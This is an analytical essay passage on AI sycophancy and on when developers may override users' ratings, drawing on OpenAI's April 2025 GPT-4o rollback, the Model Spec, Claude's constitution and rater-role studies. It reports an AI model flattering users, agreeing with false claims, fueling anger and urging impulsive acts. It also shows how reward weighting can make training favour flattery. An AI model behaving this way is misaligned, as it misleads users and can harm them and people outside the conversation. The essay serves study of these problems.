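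Personal conflicts rarely have such a clear answer. The best reason to discount the influence of agreement here is often that the user asked for an outside opinion and only got their own view back. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister unfairly is asking for a judgment that could go against them, but someone who says they've had a terrible argument and just want to vent isn't, and may need only sympathy at that moment. Both could give the same supportive reply the same high rating, so the developer has to look at the request.

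The sister also has an interest in the answer, but she can't rate it. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Harsanyi would exclude spiteful preferences, but wanting support against a sister isn't malicious, so his reason for exclusion doesn't apply here. But if a good assistant respects people outside the conversation, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, it can support the user and still ask how the argument looked to the sister.

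Participants who received approval were more inclined to return to the same adviser, but each had only one session, so the experiments can't show whether an assistant leads people to develop a taste for approval.

In matters of taste, there may be nothing to get wrong. If a user loves their new orange kitchen and the assistant says it sounds cheerful, a rater who likes the reply hasn't missed a fact. The experiments on conflicts provide little evidence about such cases because they studied disputes between people, not matters of taste. Agreement becomes risky again when the user relies on it for something else. If the user asks whether orange will put off buyers, the answer depends on other people's tastes, which the assistant can be wrong about.

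### When stated wishes and ratings conflict

A developer might try to avoid these rulings by asking people what they want from an AI. Participants in PRISM, who came from 75 countries and also scored chatbots' responses, each wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied these statements. One researcher sorted all of them by the values they mentioned, and a second independently sorted a tenth. The two agreed only moderately, so the study's percentages are approximate.

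Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value reached a quarter. But they meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Some wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, or peer-reviewed results. Others wanted facts that are unpopular or that they believed "political correctness" was hiding. On a disputed question, an answer that reports only the expert consensus would satisfy the second group but might look like censorship to the third. A developer who trains for "truthfulness" because people asked for it still has to choose among these meanings.

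The researchers also checked the factual claims in 50 of the conversations. Twelve responses made such claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale take this as a sign that training on ratings can make a model less truthful without anyone noticing. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they show how a person's rating can conflict with their stated wish even when they don't want two different things. A user who wants the truth but overlooks an error hasn't got what they wanted, so correcting the rating would serve their wish.

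The conflict is harder to resolve when the person hasn't overlooked anything. Suppose a participant writes that an AI should be reserved, then gives the highest scores to the friendliest answers. The statement isn't necessarily the better guide to what the participant wants. Participants wrote down what came to mind first, and someone who doesn't mention politeness may take it for granted. They also had to propose principles for every task, while a score concerns one answer on one occasion. The participant may want a reserved assistant in general but have liked a friendly one that day.

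The developer could show the participant both the statement and the scores and ask which should count. Some will revise the statement. Others will say that they were charmed and wish they hadn't been, and that gives the developer the kind of reason Goodin looks for. If the developer can't ask, it would be safer to leave the ratings as they are and offer users a setting. Many participants wrote their instructions this way, with one rule "by default" and another "if requested". A setting works for tone and length, but it isn't enough for false medical advice, which a user can't sensibly choose without knowing that it is false.

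About 18% of the participants objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. A developer could cite this objection to justify removing flattery, since flattery influences people. But the same participants could also object to the developer deciding which answers are good for them, especially if they never hear about it.

The table applies the three grounds to each influence. The verdicts assume that the developer has checked the facts each one depends on.

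| Influence | Mistake of fact | Excluded content or origin | Off the question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length that repeats or wanders | Yes, if the rater didn't notice | No | Yes, if the user wanted a brief answer | Override |
| Length that adds relevant detail | No | No | Only if the user wanted a brief answer | Keep, and fit it to the request |
| Warmth with no loss of accuracy | Only if the rater takes it for expertise or real feeling | No | Only if raters were judging accuracy alone | Keep, and let users adjust it |
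| Warmth that weakens a correction | Yes, if the rater missed the error | No | Yes, if the user asked about a fact | Restore the correction and keep the warmth |
| Agreement with a false claim | Yes, unless the rater knows the claim is false | Possible, if the product cultivated the taste | Yes, if the user asked about a fact | Override |
| Taking the user's side in a conflict | Often, if the user thinks the assistant is impartial | Possible, but one session can't show it | Yes, if the user asked for an outside opinion | Override for outside opinions, and otherwise keep the sympathy |
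| Agreement on taste | Only if the user takes it for independent judgment | Weak | Rarely | Keep |

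## The reasons AI companies give for overriding ratings

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and took their side too readily. Users who tried it before the launch had seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days and had to defend its decision publicly, publishing two explanations. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their assistants contain further reasons not to simply give users what they approve of.

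### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several rewards, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the *Model Spec*, its public document on how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check.

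Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer's overall lead is

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

If the weight $w$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and nobody's opinion of flattery changes, the flattering answer goes from trailing by 0.4 points to leading by 0.2 points. Training then encourages flattery instead of discouraging it.

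So OpenAI was already overriding some of its users' liking for agreement before April, and the update accidentally weakened that override. The company didn't disclose what the primary signal consisted of. If it came from paid raters, the conflict was between users and raters as well as between users and the company.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

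Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", thought this one "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model that users liked, and it chose to launch.

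The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, volunteers could try a model early and comment on it.

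### The testers' unease and the users' approval

OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agreed, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". This seems more obvious in hindsight than it would have at the time, because the testers had noticed that something was wrong without identifying what it was. One good warning also doesn't show that testers' unease is usually a better guide than users' approval. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out to be fine.

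By the time the company withdrew the update, it also had evidence beyond its testers' feedback. Many users had complained, and the flattery had become news. Willison (2025) called it "a big story" and reported hearing from several journalists. Some users had approved of the new model and others had objected to it, and the same person may have done both. The rollback therefore didn't impose the company's taste on contented users.

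OpenAI's account gives no figures for either reaction, so outsiders can't tell whether most users disliked the update. Counting complaints wouldn't show this, because annoyed people are more likely to complain. Thumbs-up clicks have a similar problem, since users choose whether to click.

There is still a reason, from the users' own point of view, to give the complaints more weight. A click rates one answer. Someone who has used the model for two days may have learned that it praises every idea, which no single answer could have revealed. That could change what they think of the praise they liked on the first day. But the users in the A/B test may have had time to learn the same thing, and OpenAI doesn't report how long they used the model.

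The company could also appeal to an existing rule. The *Model Spec* dates from May 2024, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, cites the April update as an example of behavior that OpenAI's own rules prohibited. A published rule is better than a standard invented after the ratings come in, because users can know about it and object, but publishing a rule doesn't show that it is right. Users who clicked thumbs-up also weren't reporting whether an answer followed the *Model Spec*.

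In its second post, OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". "Interpret" covers two decisions here. A company that discounts thumbs-up clicks is correcting for a false belief if users thought the praise was sincere, but it is overriding a preference it understood if they knew the praise was flattery and enjoyed it.

OpenAI's promise to block launches makes this distinction more important. Some testers had been worried about tone and style, and under the new policy a similar worry could stop an update that users like. Blocking the update is reasonable if the new tone hides errors or encourages someone in distress to act rashly. If the testers merely dislike the tone, OpenAI would be putting its employees' taste ahead of its users'.

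### Several reasons for one rollback

OpenAI's reasons broadened between its two posts. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it appealed to users' long-term interest, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It also objected to dishonesty, calling the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and warned that sycophancy can be unsettling and cause distress.

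The second post emphasized safety much more. OpenAI reported that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it linked this behavior to mental health risks, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It also said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

These reasons don't all apply to the same answers. Telling someone that a dull poem is brilliant is dishonest but usually safe. Encouraging a furious user to resign tonight may be dangerous even if every sentence is true. Safety is the company's best reason to act without users' agreement, particularly when other people could get hurt. But most flattery isn't dangerous, so the company needs another reason to remove it.

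### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, users protested a change in the opposite direction. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the menu for paying subscribers offered versions of GPT-5. Many users asked for GPT-4o back, often because they found GPT-5 colder. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which it did on February 13. Outside developers could still build on the model at that point.

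People who missed GPT-4o weren't necessarily asking for the flattery of April 2025, since OpenAI had withdrawn that version months before. They may have missed its warmth, its writing style or just its familiarity. Warmth that does no harm and misleads nobody is a matter of taste, which a company has the least reason to overrule.

Their request was also more considered than a thumbs-up click. Many had used GPT-4o for months, and protesting took more effort. A company that discounts clicks because they are hasty should give more weight to a considered preference, including when it favors the warmer model. However, the comparison wasn't a fair test of the two models, because these users knew GPT-4o well and had only just started using GPT-5. Some of their attachment may have been habit.

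The release notes give no reason for retiring GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced the retirement of two other models in May 2026, it said it was continuing to retire older models "with limited usage" so that it could better serve newer ones. This is an ordinary business reason and doesn't imply that the remaining users were mistaken, but such retirements can still leave people without the assistant they prefer.

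OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of its newer models. On January 22, 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default and noted that users can also set warmth and emoji use themselves. On February 10, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it said changes to the tone and flow of GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read, with fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullet points.

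In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time its reasoning model spends on an answer because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It therefore acts on users' preference for speed but treats their preference for agreement as a warning. That can be consistent, but only if the company can explain how the two preferences differ.

### Which preferences a user may express by behavior

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sorts the *Model Spec*'s rules by how hard they are to change. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Users can change defaults about tone and style without asking, because the assistant may infer what they want from context. Defaults about truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, so that any change is visible.

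The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows only an explicit instruction to override its rule against sycophancy. The assistant can infer what tone a user wants from their behavior, so it may start joking if the user keeps joking. But users have to say so if they want it to agree with them, so it shouldn't start distorting history because a user seems pleased whenever it agrees with them about history.

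This is a sensible way to treat the influences differently. People who enjoy a friendlier tone get what they enjoyed, but a person who likes being told they are right may have wanted to be right. Requiring an explicit instruction separates these cases, because a person who requests flattery knows that the result is flattery. However, the rule covers only what an assistant does in a conversation, not how much weight the developer should give to users' thumbs-up clicks when training the default behavior.

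The edition illustrates the rule with a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night meal in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. OpenAI approves of a reply that praises the poem's details, suggests an improvement and mentions the syllable count. It rejects a shorter reply that only praises the poem. In another example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The assistant may comfort the user but may not promise that she will.

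OpenAI allows exceptions to honesty, however. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, it approves of an evasive answer because a child may be listening. OpenAI also ranks an outside developer's instructions above a user's, so a business that builds a product on the model could override the default and have it flatter customers who never asked for flattery. OpenAI's separate usage policies may forbid the business to mislead people, but the rule against sycophancy doesn't by itself guarantee that users are flattered only if they choose to be.

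### The rules on flattery, engagement and reliance

Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, version of January 21, 2026) connects sycophancy with encouraging people to use or rely on Claude more than is good for them. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But if they have said they want to become a better programmer, simply handing over the code may not help them.

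The constitution also covers people who rely on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. As in OpenAI's example of the user who cheated, the assistant can avoid the harm without withholding sympathy.

The table sorts the main reasons in both companies' documents.

| Document | Reason | Kind of reason |
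|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first post on the rollback | The company gave short-term feedback too much weight | Long-term interest |
| OpenAI, first post on the rollback | The supportive answers were disingenuous | Honesty |
| OpenAI, second post on the rollback | Answers that fuel anger or urge impulsive acts put people at risk | Safety |
| OpenAI, *Model Spec* of October 2025 | Sycophancy "erodes trust" | Honesty or reputation |
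| Askell and colleagues, on reliance | People should rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse | Endorsement on reflection |
| Askell and colleagues, on engagement | Technology can serve short-term interests at a long-term cost | Long-term interest |
| Askell and colleagues, on flattery | People often regard flattery as corrosive | Shared moral judgment |

OpenAI says that sycophancy erodes trust, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the approving source more, at least in the short term. OpenAI may mean that trust falls once people discover the flattery, which is a testable prediction. Or it may mean that flattery makes trust undeserved, which is an objection to dishonesty and would hold even if nobody noticed.

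Shared moral judgment is a different kind of reason, because it doesn't depend on what the individual user would want. Askell and colleagues want Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life, so that it can serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. They write that people often see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, but also see paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful.

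Armstrong and Mindermann suggested shared judgments of this kind as a source of normative assumptions. These judgments give the company a firmer basis than its own taste, but they are too general to determine how much praise a weak story should get. They can also conflict, as when a user asks the assistant to stop criticizing and just be nice.

### Reflection as a prediction and as a process

OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec* several times. In August 2026, according to the release notes, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears directly on whether they agree with mistaken users. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on October 29, 2026. The new version is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and support for human agency.

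In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The first would tend to flatter people, and the second would be paternalistic because it would substitute its own judgment for theirs.

OpenAI wants its model to avoid both by helping people reflect. If someone has written an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. The user still makes the final choice.

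A company that trains against thumbs-up clicks can't follow that advice so easily. If it removes flattery because it expects users to reject it on reflection, it has acted on that prediction before any of them have reflected. OpenAI could reply that it has to choose some default, and that a user who wants more praise can ask for it. This is a good reply for praise, which people know how to ask for, but a weaker one for changes that users don't know about, such as a different weight on their clicks.

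Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers. The angry email is an easy case, because many people have regretted sending one. A harder case would be a discouraged writer who, after reflection, says she knows the assistant's praise is inflated but wants it anyway because it keeps her writing.

Anthropic's standard has a similar problem. Askell and colleagues mention both what a person would endorse on reflection and what is in the person's genuine interest, and these can conflict. Someone who relies on Claude every evening may endorse doing so on reflection and still be lonelier because of it. Philosophers dispute whether a person's reflective judgment has authority over their actual wishes, but a company that appeals to such a judgment should at least try to find out what it is.

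### Whether users endorse the correction

OpenAI's account of the rollback doesn't report any test of this kind. The company could have shown people the flattering answers they had given a thumbs-up, told them how often the model praised other people's ideas, and asked which version they wanted as the default. The early trials for volunteers could include such a test, although volunteers may not resemble other users.

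*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure whether its models follow its rules. A model could pass all of them and still behave in a way that most users would reject after careful thought. The tests can show that a correction worked as OpenAI intended, but not that the people whose approval it overrode agree with it.

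The company also collects public comments on the document, and the release notes credit public input for several improvements in September 2025. This comes closer to asking for endorsement. But people who approve a general rule against flattery, or say in a survey that they want honesty, may still prefer a particular compliment when they see it beside an honest answer, and the company needs to resolve that conflict.

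The other reasons need different evidence. To support an honesty objection, a company can compare the assistant's praise with independent judgments of the work, and check whether the assistant's factual answers change with the user's opinion. To support a claim about long-term interest, it has to follow people for months. To support a safety objection, it has to look for harm, including to people outside the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that approval made participants less willing to make amends, which is some evidence of such harm, though only over a short period.

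Even with good evidence, someone would have to make a value judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that what it means for a model to be helpful and safe is "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making". If a company showed that flattery makes people happier but slightly worse at judging their own work, someone would still have to decide which effect matters more.

### Commercial motives on both sides

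A company that overrides users' liking for agreement may be giving up revenue, which makes its stated reasons more believable. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the adviser that approved of them. OpenAI's A/B test for the April update measured patterns of use, so if flattery made people use ChatGPT more, the company could have counted that as an improvement.

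But a scandal over flattery can be expensive too. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success and regard help that creates serious risks for the company as undesirable, partly because such help could damage Anthropic's reputation. So a company could remove flattery for the sake of its users, its reputation or both.

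OpenAI has made commitments that limit the incentive to flatter users. In September 2025, it added a section to the *Model Spec* that forbids its models to pursue revenue as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and OpenAI wants the assistant to mention that the free plan may be enough. In March 2026, OpenAI described the section as a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI still decides which time counts as beneficial.

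One later change fits this commitment. In March 2026, according to the release notes, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in GPT-5.3 Instant. The change could lower usage if such phrases keep people talking, but it could be good for business if they annoy people and drive them away.

Competition between companies doesn't reliably prevent flattery. OpenAI gives outside developers wide freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose customers. But if users return to whichever assistant agrees with them, competition will reward flattery.

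OpenAI could have acted as it did in 2025 out of concern for its users or only for its popularity. It launched the April update when its test users approved of it and withdrew it after others complained. In August it removed GPT-4o, then restored it to paying subscribers when they protested.

If a company held back an update for being too flattering, even though users liked it and nobody complained, that would distinguish the two motives. OpenAI's promise to block launches despite good A/B tests covers this case. But the public never sees an update that a company holds back, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps its promise unless it publishes the decision and how much test users liked the model.

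## Who has the standing to decide

A person or body has standing to decide when others should follow its ruling because of who it is, and not only because the ruling is correct. A soccer referee's offside call counts even when it is wrong and a spectator had a better view. OpenAI may have been right to withdraw its flattering update, and the users who liked it may have been wrong, but being right would not by itself give OpenAI the standing to decide.

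Raters might have this kind of standing, or they might just be working for someone who does. Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers can give raters, and the developers' reasons for overruling a rating have to fit the rater's role.

### Three roles for a rater

In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgments to more cases than the designers have time for. If the designers want short answers and the raters choose long ones, the designers can overrule the raters, because the ratings were only meant to reproduce the designers' view.

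In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either a fact, such as whether an answer about a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. Designers who ignore a rating merely because they disagree with it are being irrational. They can overrule a rating about a fact if they have better evidence. They can correct ratings of a community's opinion if the sample was poor or the question was confusing, but not because they dislike that opinion.

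In the authority model, the raters are a "mini-legislature" whose judgments bind the designers because the raters represent the public. The designers may set limits in advance, but they can't overrule the group just because they think it is mistaken. Coyne finds it implausible that a single rater has such authority. The group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company probably has to consent to being bound.

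The table summarizes what each role implies. The last column applies his distinctions to a preference for longer answers.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | When designers may override the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy | Compare them with the designers' answers | Whenever they disagree with it |
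| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true | See whether raters agree with each other | When better evidence shows that length misled the raters |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community | What the community would think | Expect disagreement, and don't treat it as error | When the sample or question distorted the result |
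| Authority | A random, representative group | What the system should be allowed to do | Expect disagreement, and don't treat it as error | When the group exceeds limits set in advance |

For questions of fact, the evidence model draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities. If an odd number $n$ of raters judge independently, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

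$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 raters is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if a flattering tone lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, a majority of 5 is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%. A developer who can show that flattery has this effect has a good reason to discount even a large majority. This finding is a weaker objection to a group with authority, because the group's standing doesn't depend on being right every time.

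Some of these roles can't be combined. If a company picks raters because they agree with its designers, the raters lose the independence that would give them authority. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors were chosen at random and partly because juries tend to get things right.

### Whose preferences the early assistants learned

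OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to Coyne, they also counted it against applicants for the rating work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Under this extension model, OpenAI was entitled to overrule a rater's preference for longer answers, but it couldn't cite the ratings as independent support for its own taste. If researchers who like short answers hire raters who like them too, the ratings will favor short answers whatever the public thinks.

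Anthropic took a different approach in 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues collected the ratings in HH-RLHF. They wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret [helpfulness and harmlessness] as they see fit". They removed a few people for very poor work but didn't select raters for agreement. Coyne classes this as the evidence model, because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". By that standard, Anthropic could overrule a rater who had missed a factual error. It would have been harder to justify overruling a rater who thought a warm answer was more helpful, because Anthropic had left the meaning of "helpful" to the raters.

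*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between prescriptive instructions, which impose one definition, and descriptive ones, which let raters use their own. In one of its examples, DeepMind's guidelines for GopherCite, a system that supports its answers with quotations, included the rule that "answers which make you read less are better". A rater who rewarded padding would have broken that rule, so correcting the rating would not override any judgment the rater had been asked to make.

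Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. One rater might favor a short answer because OpenAI seems to want one, and another might favor a long answer because users seem to prefer it. The developer can't later tell whether removing the effect of length corrects these ratings or overrides them.

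Coyne is more worried about companies that describe one role in public and use another. Suppose a company announces that a representative panel chose its assistant's tone, but its staff had dropped the panelists who disagreed with them. If the tone then harms somebody, the company can blame the panel for a decision its own staff made. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from three other philosophers. He identifies smaller inconsistencies in published work, such as a discussion channel through which Anthropic's researchers may have influenced raters whose independent judgment they wanted. He presents the more serious deception as a risk and doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic committed it. OpenAI can hardly have done so with InstructGPT, since it stated whose preferences it was using.

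### Discretion without reasons or appeal

Even clear instructions leave a rater with some choices to make. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this freedom with a judge's discretion. They distinguish cases where the principles a rater is given agree on the better answer, cases where the principles conflict, and cases where no principle favors either answer. In a conflict, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. For a user who feels unwell, for example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts.

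Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two safety datasets, one of them the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs. When the principles agreed on an answer, raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in the second dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary.

The label "arbitrary" is too strong. The raters had never seen this list, and Anthropic had told them to use their own understanding of harm. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favored, so the 28.9% measures disagreement with one model's interpretation of a borrowed list. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, its rate was below 1%, as one would expect. Whoever writes the list also decides which influences count as legitimate. This list has no principle about brevity or courtesy, so a rater who picked the more courteous answer against the listed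 principles would count as arbitrary, even though courtesy might be a good reason.

Their comparison with courts is still useful. A judge normally gives reasons, and a higher court can review the decision. A rater usually gives no reasons to the developer or the public, and nobody can appeal the choice, though it may affect millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues want developers to record these choices and the reasons for them, and to publish measures of discretion with their datasets and models.

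They also found that training may not preserve raters' priorities. They ranked the principles by how often each prevailed when principles conflicted, then counted how many pairs an AI model ranked in the opposite order from the raters. On HH-RLHF, reward models they had trained on the ratings reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs. Two language models trained with those reward models reversed 44% and 71%, no better than before the training. The researchers asked these models which answer they preferred and did not study the answers they wrote, so the gap may differ in ordinary use. Still, a panel with every right to rank honesty above friendliness could get an assistant that ranks friendliness higher.

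Published research often doesn't make clear whose judgments it uses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 91% didn't identify a group of people whose values the AI should follow. One paper listed sycophancy, which other developers call a bias, alongside conciseness as a preference to train for.

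These percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers read each paper. They report average agreement of about 85%, but their figures for the individual questions average about 70%. They also write that 29 papers gave the number of raters and that 77% of the papers using human raters didn't. If both figures were right, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The reliance on preferences is also partly a result of the search, because the researchers looked for papers citing four influential works, most of which deal with training on human feedback.

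Their most important finding for raters is a trend they call "alignment without humans". Some of the papers describe people as unreliable, slow or too expensive, and use AI judges or simulated people instead. An AI judge can provide evidence, for instance by spotting a false claim, but it can't represent the public, because nobody chose it to do so and it isn't a member of the public. A company that replaces its raters with an AI judge can therefore no longer claim authority from the raters' standing, and has to rely on its own standing or on a process for choosing the judge's principles.

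### Style, politics and where agreement belongs

Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality a developer wants, with the raters' role matched to the question. He thinks the designers' property rights and reputation entitle them to decide whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral. They may ask raters what customers like, but they aren't morally required to, because "others lack standing in this matter".

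The argument that a company can decide because it owns the AI is plausible up to a point. A restaurant owner can decide how spicy the food is, and customers who dislike it can eat elsewhere. But ownership only gives the owner permission to serve bland food, and doesn't show that people who like spicy food are mistaken. A company that relies on its property right should therefore say that it prefers a cooler tone, instead of calling users' taste for warmth a bias. And if flattery is a matter of style, the same right permits the company to flatter people as much as to stop.

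Coyne treats political controversy differently. He asks whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, and thinks the public should have authority because the decision affects democratic life. Yet he accepts that there is an objective answer to who won, and elsewhere he assigns questions of fact to the evidence model. The two views are consistent if the public decides only whether the assistant should discuss the election, so that a panel could legitimately vote for refusal but could not change which answer is accurate.

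He leaves open whether his models help to explain sycophancy. Agreement resembles style in that a developer can adjust it along with the tone, but it is also a judgment about whether users are right, and Cheng and colleagues found that it can change what users believe. A property right over the assistant's manner doesn't obviously cover the effects of that manner on users' beliefs, and even less obviously covers the effects on people they have quarreled with.

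His advice to separate the qualities suggests how to divide the question. Suppose a user insists that the losing candidate won. Evidence should settle whether the assistant may agree, because who won is a question of fact, and neither the user's approval nor the company's ownership counts. The company can decide how gently the assistant disagrees, and the user can adjust this, since it is a matter of style.

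A user's quarrel with a sister is a harder case, because there may be no fact that settles who was right, and reasonable people disagree about how far an adviser should challenge someone. Coyne would allow either the company or a representative group to decide how far the AI should go. The group has the better claim when the AI's advice also harms the sister, since she is neither a customer nor an owner of the company. In matters of taste, such as the color of a kitchen, the company and the user can decide together how much the AI should agree with the user.

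### Companies, raters and users

Besides claiming ownership, companies can also argue that if they make the final decision, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Coyne warns that giving raters independent authority could leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for the harm an assistant does. A company could reasonably refuse to be bound by a panel that wants the assistant to validate whatever a distressed user believes, because the company would have to answer for the result. This argument supports a veto over dangerous answers much more than a veto over harmless compliments, for which nobody is likely to hold the company responsible.

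Paid raters have a weaker claim. The public didn't choose them, and most of the answers they judge will go to other people. Their knowledge and honest opinions deserve weight as evidence, but doing the work doesn't entitle them to set the tone of the answers everyone gets. They could fairly object if a company told them they were representing the public and then discarded the ratings it disliked.

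Individual users have the best claim to decide how an assistant speaks to them, because choosing a setting for their own assistant doesn't require standing over other people's. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to letting people customize its models.

Even with settings, somebody has to choose the default for people who never change it, and OpenAI itself calls defaults "powerful". A user's authority also covers only the user's own affairs. The writer from the earlier example can ask for gentle criticism of her story, but a user can't consent on a sister's behalf to one-sided advice.

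### Two attempts to ask the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried giving the public a say over an assistant's principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot participants without that background had often given poor responses. They also couldn't balance the sample by race.

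Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The researchers started with 21 examples, removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive proposals and rules the training couldn't implement, and ended up with 275 statements. They ranked these by a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $g$ is one of two groups of people who tended to vote alike, and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a member of that group agrees with statement $s$. Suppose the first group contains 65% of participants and the second 35%, and that 95% of the first group and 40% of the second support a statement. About 76% of all participants then support it, but its score is only 0.38. The researchers accepted statements that scored at least about 0.72.

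In this process, a statement could pass only with at least 72% support in both groups, so minorities had more protection than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the groups came from voting patterns, so a minority too small to form its own group had no such protection.

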